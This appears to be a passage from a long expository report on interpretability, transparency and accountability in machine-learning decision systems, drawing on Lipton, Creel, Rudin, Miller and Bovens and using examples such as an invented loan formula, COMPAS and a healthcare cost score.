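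A decision tree 20 tests deep can have more than a million leaves, although scoring one applicant takes at most 20 tests. Lipton suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the model's size and one on the work needed for a prediction. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that being able to trace one path does not make a whole model transparent. If it did, a program would count as transparent even if the only path anyone could trace led to an error message.

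A model is decomposable if a person can state what each input, number and calculation means. The loan formula also passes this test. The 500-feature model passes only if its features have plain meanings, but developers often combine and transform raw data so heavily that the resulting features don't. Even a feature with a plain meaning can have a misleading weight. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If those features are missing, vaccination may appear to raise the risk because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often.

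Neural networks often take in raw data, so their inputs may be more meaningful than those of a linear model with heavily engineered features. But their hidden units usually have no meaning anyone can state.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Statisticians understand how logistic regression is fitted and can prove that training finds a single best solution if no feature is redundant and no formula perfectly separates defaulters from repayers. They have no comparable guarantee that training a deep network will succeed on a new problem.

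| Level | Four-number loan formula | Linear model with 500 features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | No, in practice | Only if it is very small |
| Decomposability | Yes | Only if the features have plain meanings | Often for the inputs, rarely for the hidden units |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |

Decomposability is the most useful of these properties for finding a fault like the asthma rule, because a doctor can object to a weight only if they understand what it represents. Algorithmic transparency does not prevent such faults. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project learned the asthma pattern even though its training procedure was well understood. Simulatability alone also helps little, because a clerk can correctly calculate the ten-unit network's output without learning how utilisation affects it.

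Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they mean. Lipton adds that people have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

A lender or hospital runs its model inside a larger computer system, and that system can go wrong even if the model is simple. Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about such a system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a given run, with its specific data and machine.

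Creel applies functional transparency to both the training procedure and the finished model, so engineers can have it for how a network was trained but not for the network itself.

Suppose the lender's code turns a blank income field into a zero. The approved applicant from the earlier comparison had an estimated risk of 9.5%, but if their income failed to load, the system would calculate a risk of 22.3% and refuse the loan. Nobody could discover this from the formula. A programmer could see in the code how the system treats blanks, but would need a record of the run to know that it had happened to this applicant.

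Coding errors can go undetected for years in software that experts use all the time. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Creel argues that people can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others, and should seek whichever suits their purpose. A developer who has to repair a system needs structural transparency, along with records of the runs that failed. A patient or borrower mainly needs to know which facts about them the system used in their own run, and whether those facts were right. They also need to know roughly what the score predicts, but they have little use for the code.

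An auditor needs to know the algorithm and to see the records of thousands of runs, including the data used. Creel gives the example of a score that uses past arrests to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest members of one race more often for the same crimes, the score will reflect that bias, and an auditor who reads only the algorithm or the code will miss it.

Creel and Lipton disagree about LIME, which fits a simple formula around one prediction. Creel says LIME's short list of symptoms gives doctors a partial form of functional transparency, while a step-by-step trace of the diagnostic model would be useless to them. But Creel acknowledges that the diagnostic model never uses LIME's formula. Lipton classifies LIME as a post-hoc explanation, which may be informative without revealing how a model works. Lipton's classification is safer, because a doctor who reads LIME's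 list is inspecting LIME's formula, not the model.

### Three sources of opacity

An institution that wants to be transparent has to know why people find its model opaque. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarizes them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of the technical skill to read code, and a mismatch between calculations in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she separated them because they call for different remedies.

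Disclosure directly removes opacity caused by secrecy. Müller gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even though it could find out the reasons, and calls this shallow opacity. The bank could end it whenever it chose. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* cautions that secrecy can be hard to end in practice, and that ending it is not always desirable.

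If the borrower lacks the skill to read a model's code or formula, publishing it will not help. The borrower needs a statement in ordinary language or help from someone who can read the formula. Institutions can lack the skill too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points to a gap between specialist knowledge and institutions' capacity to review it. A regulator without statisticians would gain little from receiving a lender's model.

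If a model is opaque because of its scale and complexity, publishing all of it does not make it clear even to experts. Müller calls this standard or black-box opacity, and uses "deep opacity" for cases in which experts could not remove the opacity even with their best efforts. The institution could switch to a simpler model or supply post-hoc explanations, which are useful only if they are faithful to the model.

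A model's developers can also disclose facts that people can understand without following its calculation, such as what it predicts, whose records they used, and how often it is wrong for different groups.

Many models are opaque for all three reasons, so a supplier that ended its secrecy would remove only one of them.

### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is the best-known critique of disclosure and lists ten limits of transparency. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), Ananny and Crawford think the ideal of transparency wrongly equates seeing something with knowing it and assumes that a system won't change while people examine it. For example, if a lender retrains its model every month, a formula it publishes could be out of date before anyone finishes checking it.

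They also argue that looking inside a system does not give people power over it. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which rates AI developers on how much they disclose, organizations often continue bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them to stop. A borrower who learns that a lender uses an unfair rule still needs someone who can make the lender change it.

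Disclosure can make matters worse. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that it can give people a false sense of power, shift the burden of checking onto users, and be used to hide information. For example, the lender could send every refused applicant the complete set of trees, burying the one missed payment that mattered. People with the least technical training would have the most trouble finding it. Companies may also treat transparency as a game, trying to look open without sharing anything valuable.

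This is a strong argument against relying on disclosure alone, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because anyone who wants to put pressure on a lender first has to know what the lender is doing. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) describes Ananny and Crawford's conclusion as a call to hold a system accountable by examining the relationships and contexts around it, as well as its parts and data. For the lender, that would mean asking who set the 20% limit, who profits from it, and who can overrule a refusal.

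### What disclosure costs

Disclosure also has drawbacks. The best-measured is gaming, for example when an applicant gets a higher card limit just to lower their utilisation. *Transparency* (2017) warns more generally that people whose interests conflict with a system's purpose can use transparency to manipulate it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how much less accurately models predict when people know their rules, in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some digital lenders do to set credit limits. The app offered participants money if it classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much participants knew about its rule. When participants knew the rule, the predictive performance of standard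 models fell by 23% on average.

The researchers also designed models that account for gaming. They first paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each one was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. In a simplified version of the mathematics, changing a habit by an amount d takes effort (c/2)d², and the model rewards each unit of the habit with a weight β. The person gains βd − (c/2)d², which is largest when d = β/c. People therefore fake a habit more if it has a large weight or is easy to change. Giving less weight to easily faked habits reduces gaming but makes the model somewhat less accurate on honest data. Disclosing these models reduced their performance by only about 8%.

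The figures come from small cash rewards, not loans, so we can't use them to estimate how much disclosure would cost a real lender. Applicants may try harder to manipulate their data for a mortgage than for a small reward, but a payment record is also harder to fake than a text message. Björkegren and colleagues recount that local officials in Colombia learned the rule that decided who qualified for social programmes. The resulting manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

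Secrecy is not a complete defence either, since borrowers discover rules by trial and error or from other people. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. If paying bills on time improves a borrower's finances as well as their score, the lender should want borrowers to know that it counts.

Transparency can also put privacy at risk. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) notes that publishing a system's inputs or outputs may let outsiders identify people, especially in finance and medicine. Removing names may not prevent this. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Tyranny of Data?* that people's identities can be inferred from anonymized records of behaviour, particularly when those records are combined with other sources. The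 risk depends on what the institution discloses. Publishing the loan formula's four numbers would reveal almost nothing about any past borrower, but publishing the records used to train it could reveal a great deal.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* accepts that business interests can be a legitimate reason to refuse full disclosure. *Rideshare Transparency* adds that disclosure rules could push rival companies towards the same pricing models, leaving customers with less choice. Simple models are especially easy to copy. A competitor who knew the facts and exact risk scores of four suitably different applicants could calculate all four numbers in the loan formula. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a complicated model, even when a simple one predicts just as well.

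### Disclosure to auditors

Most of these drawbacks arise when an institution discloses its model to everyone. Defenders of transparency reply that the institution could disclose different things to different people. The lender could give an auditor its boosted trees, training data and records of past decisions, under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor could test whether the trees treat similar applicants alike and whether the lender's stated reasons match the model, then publish the findings. This would avoid giving applicants a rule to game or competitors a model to copy. The European court ruling on trade secrets similarly lets a court or data protection authority see information that may be withheld from the customer.

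*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) explains why an intermediary helps. Someone who shares information usually loses control over how the recipient uses it, which the paper calls the copy problem. An oversight body can limit the damage by receiving the information on everyone else's behalf. But that body then knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so it needs oversight too.

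Confidential audits avoid much of the gaming and reduce, but don't eliminate, the risks to privacy and trade secrets. The auditor needs the skill to examine the model, access to the version the lender currently uses, and independence from the lender, which may be paying for the audit.

An audit also cannot replace disclosure to the person affected. If the missed payment on the refused applicant's record is really someone else's, the auditor will see a valid record and a correct calculation, and only the applicant is likely to spot the mistake.

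## What makes a model understandable, and to whom?

Like opacity, understandability depends on the model, the person, and what that person is trying to do. Most researchers accept this, but they haven't agreed on what to call it, and some use the same word for opposite things.

### Five overlapping words

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define five words for the idea that people can make sense of a model. They treat understandability and intelligibility as synonyms. A model has this quality if people can grasp what it does without an explanation of its internal structure. Comprehensibility is a learning algorithm's ability to express what it has learned in a form people can read. Michalski, an early researcher, wanted algorithms to produce descriptions like a human expert's, with parts that a reader can take in as single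 chunks. "Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5" is such a chunk. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds transparency, causality and "causability", which medical researchers use for similar ideas.

The remaining two words, interpretability and explainability, cause most of the confusion. Many writers treat them as synonyms, but *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives important reasons to separate them. The table compares five definitions.

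| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain or present something in terms a human understands | No separate definition |
| Gilpin and colleagues | A description of the system's internals that its user can follow | Interpretability plus completeness, meaning an accurate account of how the system operates |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A passive property: how far the model makes sense to an observer | An active property: anything the model does to clarify its workings |
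| Burkart and Huber | A grasp of how the whole model works | Explanations for models that people cannot follow |
| Rudin | A constraint on the model's form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the field | A second model that imitates a black box |

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability can cover both the loan formula and a chart of SHAP values, since both present something in terms a person may understand, while Rudin's covers only the formula. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the term inconsistently, first calling interpretability a passive property of the model and shortly afterwards defining it as an ability to explain, in almost the same words as Doshi-Velez and Kim.

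### One word, opposite meanings

Gilpin and colleagues rank explainability above interpretability, because they hold that every explainable model is interpretable but some interpretable models are not explainable. Rudin ranks interpretability higher and regards explanation as a poor substitute for it. They disagree less than their rankings suggest, because Gilpin and colleagues expect an explanation to be accurate enough for people to anticipate the system's behaviour, and many of the post-hoc explanations that Rudin criticizes would fail that test. *GFGE* finds both rankings in the wider literature, along with writers who use the two words interchangeably.

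Sources also disagree about whether "interpretability" or "explainability" refers to a model's internals. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review by Linardatos and colleagues connects interpretability with the intuition behind a model's outputs, and explainability with its internal logic. Most participants in a recent interview study said the opposite.

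That study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), is based on interviews with 15 people who work on explaining models that process text, ten in industry and five at universities. Seven said "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. At least two of the people who called the terms interchangeable must therefore also have connected explainability with outputs. The university researchers' definitions varied more than those from industry. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, especially among people who work on medical or credit data.

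Because of this confusion, a hospital whose contract demanded "an interpretable model" might expect a formula its doctors could read, while the supplier could offer a neural network with SHAP values and cite Doshi-Velez and Kim. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) blames this kind of equivocation for much of the dispute over whether anyone can explain a neural network. It argues that people can, in the same ways that scientists explain other phenomena. In psychiatry, *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) responds to the lack of consensus by aiming for understandability instead, which it builds from transparency and interpretability.

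Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022) draw a more useful distinction in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*. They call a system interpretable to the degree that a user can intuit the cause of a decision and predict its results, and understandable to the degree that a user can find out how it works. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, turn this into advice for developers of medical models. A doctor in intensive care who sees a high mortality score needs to know which of the patient's characteristics produced it. A hospital team evaluating the same system needs to know how it works in general, for example how it combines a patient's measurements with written notes.

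Someone can predict a model's results without knowing how it works, or the reverse. A loan officer who has watched boosted trees make a thousand decisions may predict the next one well without knowing any of the tests in the trees. A programmer who could write the training software may be unable to predict a given applicant's score. Combi and colleagues also say that users can learn to predict results from experience, so by their definition a black box could become more interpretable as people get used to it.

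The terms are least confusing when "interpretable" describes only models whose form is simple enough for their intended audience to follow directly, and "post-hoc explanation" describes an account produced by a separate method after training. Understandability then covers both kinds of knowledge that Combi and colleagues separate, namely how a model works and why it gave an output. Either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation may provide this understanding, but only to some people.

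### What four people would have to be able to do

A nurse who receives an alert that a patient is deteriorating may have a minute to decide whether to call a doctor. In that time, the nurse has to be able to tell which measurements set off the alert and whether they are real, and the model's weights would be no help. If the cause was a low oxygen reading from a sensor that slipped off the patient's finger, the right response is to put the sensor back. Trends matter too, and Bakumenko and colleagues recommend showing, for instance, that a consciousness score fell steadily over six hours, not just its latest value.

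The invented lender's loan officer has more time and a different task, which is to combine the score with facts the model lacks. Suppose the refused applicant, whose estimated risk is 28.9%, proves that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. The officer can remove it from the formula and get 14.2%, which is below the 20% limit, so the lender should grant the loan. If the applicant instead shows that a new job will raise their income from 40,000 to 55,000, the risk falls only to 23.1%, which is still above the limit. The officer also has to know what the model has already counted, because marking the applicant down again for high utilisation would count the same debt twice.

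The applicant must be able to recognize a false fact and judge what would change the result. They may apply for only a few loans in their life, so nobody can expect them to learn what log-odds are. A model validator, who tests a bank's or hospital's models independently of the people who built them, can spend weeks on a model and has to understand much more. The validator must be able to say how the model will treat future applicants and find the kinds of cases it gets wrong. For instance, the validator may want to know whether the estimated risk ever falls when the number of missed payments rises. With the formula, they can rule this out by checking that one weight is positive. With 500 boosted trees, they would have to test many combinations of features, unless the developers had forced the trees to obey that rule.

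An explanation that suits one of these people may fail another. The advice to reduce utilisation to 60%, written for the applicant, is nearly useless to the validator, whose 50-page report would be useless to the nurse. Burkart and Huber therefore recommend different explanations for non-experts, experts in the field where the model is used, system developers and AI developers. They note that an overly simple explanation might even offend a doctor. Ursin, Salloch and Lindner make a similar distinction for informed consent, between the level of explanation that physicians must reach and the level that patients can expect.

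Time and experience also matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone making a decision at the bedside has only moments for an explanation, while people doing scientific work may spend hours on one. Combi and colleagues expect occasional users to want explanations often, but daily users may want them only for rare or unexpected results.

If understandability depends on the audience, a company can make almost any model sound understandable by choosing a convenient audience. For example, a neural network might be understandable in some respects to the engineers who built it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues partly deal with this by starting their definition of explainable AI with "Given an audience", so that anyone who uses it has to name one. A claim that a model is understandable should also state the purpose. Somebody can test the claim that loan officers can work out how a corrected record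 would change the score, but not the claim that "the model is interpretable".

### Why this and not that

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller (2017) draws this conclusion in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* from a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil", terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

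Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a person asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, a sufficient answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. A full explanation would also have to mention eyes, wings and stings. Naming a foil (here, the beetle) makes a short answer possible and indicates which part of the model the person doesn't understand.

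A loan decision has only two outcomes, so asking why the lender refused rather than approved narrows the answer very little. Peter Lipton showed that explaining why something happened rather than not happening requires giving all its causes. For the refused applicant, these include utilisation, the missed payment, an income too low to offset them, and the lender's 20% limit.

Other foils narrow the answer much more. If the applicant asks why the lender refused them but approved the person with 70% utilisation and no missed payments, the missed payment accounts for two-thirds of the difference in log-odds. If they ask why the lender refused them now but approved them last year, and the missed payment is the only change, it accounts for the whole difference.

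This helps explain why the ranking of reasons in an adverse action notice depends so heavily on whom the applicant is compared with. A lender that ranks reasons against the average applicant answers the question "Why am I riskier than most people?", which the applicant may not have asked. The lender could ask applicants what they had expected, but Miller acknowledges that people often don't state the foil (the alternative they have in mind) and that it can be hard to determine.

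Miller also finds that people select one or two causes from many, and that a good explanation considers what the listener already believes. Listing everything that influenced a result therefore doesn't explain it. Statistics are unsatisfying explanations unless they come with a cause. An applicant learns less from "Your estimated risk was 28.9%" than from "You missed a payment in March".

Based on this last finding, Burkart and Huber advise against including probabilities in explanations, but that advice doesn't suit every audience. Bakumenko and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. A validator also needs probabilities to check whether borrowers with a score of 28.9% default about that often.

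Most of Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to one another. Applying it to models assumes people expect the same from a machine, which is plausible but needs testing. Some philosophers also deny that every "why" question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes just want to know how a fact fits into the world. The validator who asks how a model treats utilisation may want that, in which case a single contrast would not be enough.

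### Testing whether people understand

Researchers can test understanding by giving people tasks that they could not do well without it. In a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and a new case, and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the loan formula, the new case might be an applicant with 50% utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 30,000. The estimated risk is 19.0%, so the correct prediction is that the lender grants the loan. The researcher has to choose the cases carefully, because if the lender approves 80% of the applicants in the test, a person who always answers "approved" will be right 80% of the time without understanding the model.

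In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would change it. For the refused applicant, "reduce utilisation to 60%" is a correct answer, but "reduce it to 70%" is wrong because the risk would still be too high.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest measuring whether explanations help people find errors. A researcher could plant a fault, such as a weight of −0.9 for missed payments where the formula should have +0.9, and see who notices. Finding errors and predicting outputs are separate abilities. Someone might predict the faulty model's outputs perfectly without noticing that missed payments help an applicant, and a doctor might immediately reject the asthma rule in the pneumonia model but be unable to calculate any patient's risk. A test should therefore match the job. The nurse mainly needs to spot errors and the applicant mainly needs to know what would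 change the result, while the validator has to do well on all three tests.

The most convincing experiments use real users and real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that such experiments compare a system's explanations with ones written by people. Because experts' time is expensive, researchers often give lay people a simplified task instead. The cheapest method involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model. This is reasonable only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy predicts how well people understand a model.

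Proxies for understandability can also give conflicting results. A list of 20 rules with one condition each is long by rule count, but if the first rule settles 90% of cases, a reader who works down the list checks fewer than three conditions on average. Burkart and Huber report that Freitas prefers this kind of average to a count of rules.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understood an explanation, or which of two explanations they prefer, is easier than testing their understanding, but it doesn't measure the same thing. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies and describes a scheme that separates users' satisfaction with an explanation from its effects on their mental model (their picture of how the system works) and on their task performance.

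Suppose the lender told the refused applicant only that their income was too low. The reason is short, familiar and easy to believe, so the applicant might give it the highest rating for clarity. But if they found a job that paid 55,000, the lender would refuse them again. A counterfactual test would have revealed the misunderstanding before the applicant acted on it.

Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions and can lead developers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They consider it unethical to simplify an explanation to win trust if users cannot understand what the simplification leaves out. Miller, however, suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to create trust. Such an explanation would defeat the purpose in lending, because applicants rely on the stated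 reasons to find mistakes and decide what to change, and American law requires those reasons to be accurate.

Miller argues that developers, the experts who know a model best, are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to lay users. Even experts are often dissatisfied with their own explanation tools. In the study by Dhaini and colleagues, 11 of the 15 interviewees said their current methods did not meet their needs.

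Gilpin and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels of detail, and judging a method by how much accuracy its explanations lose as they get simpler. The applicant could start with one sentence and ask for more detail. The lender would still have to test whether that sentence misled people who read no further.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One reason is that an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. At that rate, 100 of 1,000 refused applicants would get an explanation of a decision the model did not make.

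Even a surrogate that agrees with the black box almost everywhere may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model that relies on those two features can look as if it relies on race, and a surrogate that includes race will then give defendants a false reason for their scores. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

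Black boxes also make it hard to account for outside information. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, although they would see it immediately if the model were public.

Complicated inputs also introduce errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. Rudin notes that such errors have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail.

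The fidelity argument is strong against surrogates, but it doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. The lender can run the model with 60% utilisation and see the decision reverse, so the statement that 60% would have reversed it is exactly true even if the model is a black box. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help anyone combine the score with outside information, and that the smallest change that would work may differ from person to person. The loan officer who has just learned about a new job could rerun the black box with the new income. But if the model has no input for the new fact, such as a relative's offer to guarantee the loan, rerunning it will not help. The formula would at least show the officer how many log-odds the guarantee has to outweigh.

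By contrast, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, call a restriction to interpretable models "often a severe limitation". They accept that such models are as accurate as others in some applications, and that people may prefer them even when they are less accurate. With explanation methods that work on any model, a lender can replace its model without retraining staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can explain the same model differently to applicants and validators.

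Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. People who know the field have to decide what would make a model readable, and the computer has to solve a harder problem. In Rudin's version of training, it searches for the model f with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

Size might mean the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules could take impractically long, but an algorithm called CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best list. It took less than a minute on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida.

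The resulting model has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A reader can also see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object to that.

Comparing the three rules with COMPAS shows that a secret model need not be better than a public one, but not that short lists of rules can match complex machine learning. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. To support the claim about machine learning, Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally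 well.

### The price in accuracy

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state that a model's performance trades off against its transparency. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily so, at least for structured data with meaningful features, which includes most credit files and many medical records. Burkart and Huber say that developers can favour performance or transparency but may be able to achieve both.

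One of Rudin's projects predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance much more by examining the results and correcting the faults they found in the data, and their most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features. In such a project, interpretability raises accuracy because people can see what to fix, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure.

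The best-known test on credit data is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which FICO ran in 2018 with data on home-equity credit lines. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model whose parts people could inspect, instead of training a black box and explaining it. The team reported that its model was as accurate as neural networks. In healthcare, the pneumonia GA2M slightly outperformed a random forest.

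More recent credit results seem to show the opposite. In the 2026 comparison by Kanziga and colleagues, boosted trees would correctly rank about 56 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer than logistic regression would on Taiwanese credit data. That difference could be worth a lot of money to a large bank. On the East African survey data, the trees would correctly rank only about 19 more.

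The accuracy lost by choosing interpretability is the gap between the best black box and the best interpretable model, and logistic regression is rarely the most accurate interpretable model. A GA2M, for example, is more flexible, and people can still inspect it. The gaps that Kanziga and colleagues measured are therefore the most that a lender would lose by giving up boosted trees on those two datasets, and a better interpretable model might reduce the loss. Rudin similarly criticizes comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018.

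Black-box models are improving too. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to a new one. If such a model beats boosted trees on a lender's data, the lender gives up more accuracy by choosing an interpretable model, even though the interpretable model is as good as before. Since no family of models is best on all tables, a lender or hospital has to measure the accuracy gap on its own data, and do so again when better models appear.

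The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and text, where single pixels and words mean little by themselves. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into those models too. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed people who work with text, and several said that models designed to be explainable often perform worse.

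Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations take this comparison seriously. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital could then decide whether a gain of, say, 0.01 AUC was worth using a model its doctors could not check.

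The milder rule has a loophole, because a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to work hard on the interpretable alternative. It could fit a crude logistic regression and report a large gap in accuracy. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to discourage this, but critics could expose a weak comparison only if they had the data to build a better model themselves. The rule would work better if a regulator or an independent team could train the interpretable model on the same records.

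## What makes a decision accountable?

A decision is accountable when somebody with power over the decision-maker can demand to know the reasons for it. This depends on relations between people and institutions, so inspecting a model cannot show whether its decisions are accountable. For example, a lender could use a formula that anyone can read and explain every refusal clearly, but still ignore applicants who prove that their records are wrong if nobody had the power to demand an explanation.

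### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that the term "accountability" has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. A company that publishes a flattering report whenever it likes is not accountable, because it has no obligation to report and nobody in particular can question it. Some scholars think it is enough for the actor to report, justify and debate its conduct, but Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum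 need not impose the sanction itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish an agency, but they can expose its mistakes to a parliament that can put pressure on it.

The table applies the definition to the refused loan and to the score that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

| Part of the definition | Refused loan | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lender | UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the score |
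| Forum | A court that hears the applicant's claim | New York's insurance and health regulators |
| Duty to explain and justify | Give the reasons for the refusal and defend them as lawful | Show that the score's results are not discriminatory |
| Questions | Which facts did the lender use, and were they true? | Why predict cost, and how ill are the patients at each score? |
| Judgement | Whether the refusal was lawful | Whether the score discriminates |
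| Possible consequences | Damages | Having to stop using the score |

People count as a forum only if the decision-maker is obliged to answer them. An applicant who phones to complain does not count if the lender can ignore the complaint. The researchers who exposed the cost score asked questions and passed judgement, but they weren't a forum either, because the developer had no obligation to answer them. Their evidence mattered because regulators could act on it.

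Most organisations answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A lender's shareholders ask about losses, while a court asks about discrimination, so a model may satisfy one but not the other. Publishing the model would help both, but Bovens regards transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because it does not guarantee that any forum will examine what the lender discloses.

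Bovens wrote about public officials, and Maranke Wieringa extended his definition of accountability to algorithms in *What to Account for When Accounting for Algorithms* (2020), a review of 242 articles. Wieringa describes a network of accounts covering a system's life, in which developers, decision-makers and users each answer for what they did. A forum can ask for an account of one part or of the whole system.

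The cost score shows why both are needed. Its developers could truthfully have said that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The hospital could have said that it treated everyone above the 97th percentile alike. Each account would have been satisfactory by itself, and only someone who asked about the whole system would have questioned why the hospital used predicted costs to decide which patients got help for their illnesses.

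### Can an algorithm answer for itself?

Burkart and Huber write that one goal of explainability is to "make an algorithm accountable for its actions", and a system can be accountable only if it can explain and justify its decisions.

By Bovens's definition, a model cannot literally be accountable. Software can attach reasons to every refusal, and the lender could add a program that answers questions about them, but the model has no obligations, and no court can order it to pay damages. Retraining or deleting it is not an equivalent consequence, because accountability works partly by anticipation. Bovens notes that actors who expect a bad judgement adjust their policies beforehand. Deleting one loan formula does not improve the next in this way, but the people who write the next one might take more care if they had to answer for the last.

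One of Burkart and Huber's examples supports this view. After a self-driving car crashes, they say, people want to know the reasons so that they can fix the system and sue the person responsible. The explanation is then evidence against that person. Their statement is defensible if it means explainability helps people account for decisions they made with a model.

Accountability doesn't always require an explanation. A court could hold a hospital liable for relying on a sepsis score it had never tested, whether or not anyone could explain the score. The hospital might also have to answer for buying a model that nobody could explain.

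Holding the algorithm responsible can also protect the people who chose to use it. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. The authorities relied on the results because "computer said so".

### Developer, hospital and doctor

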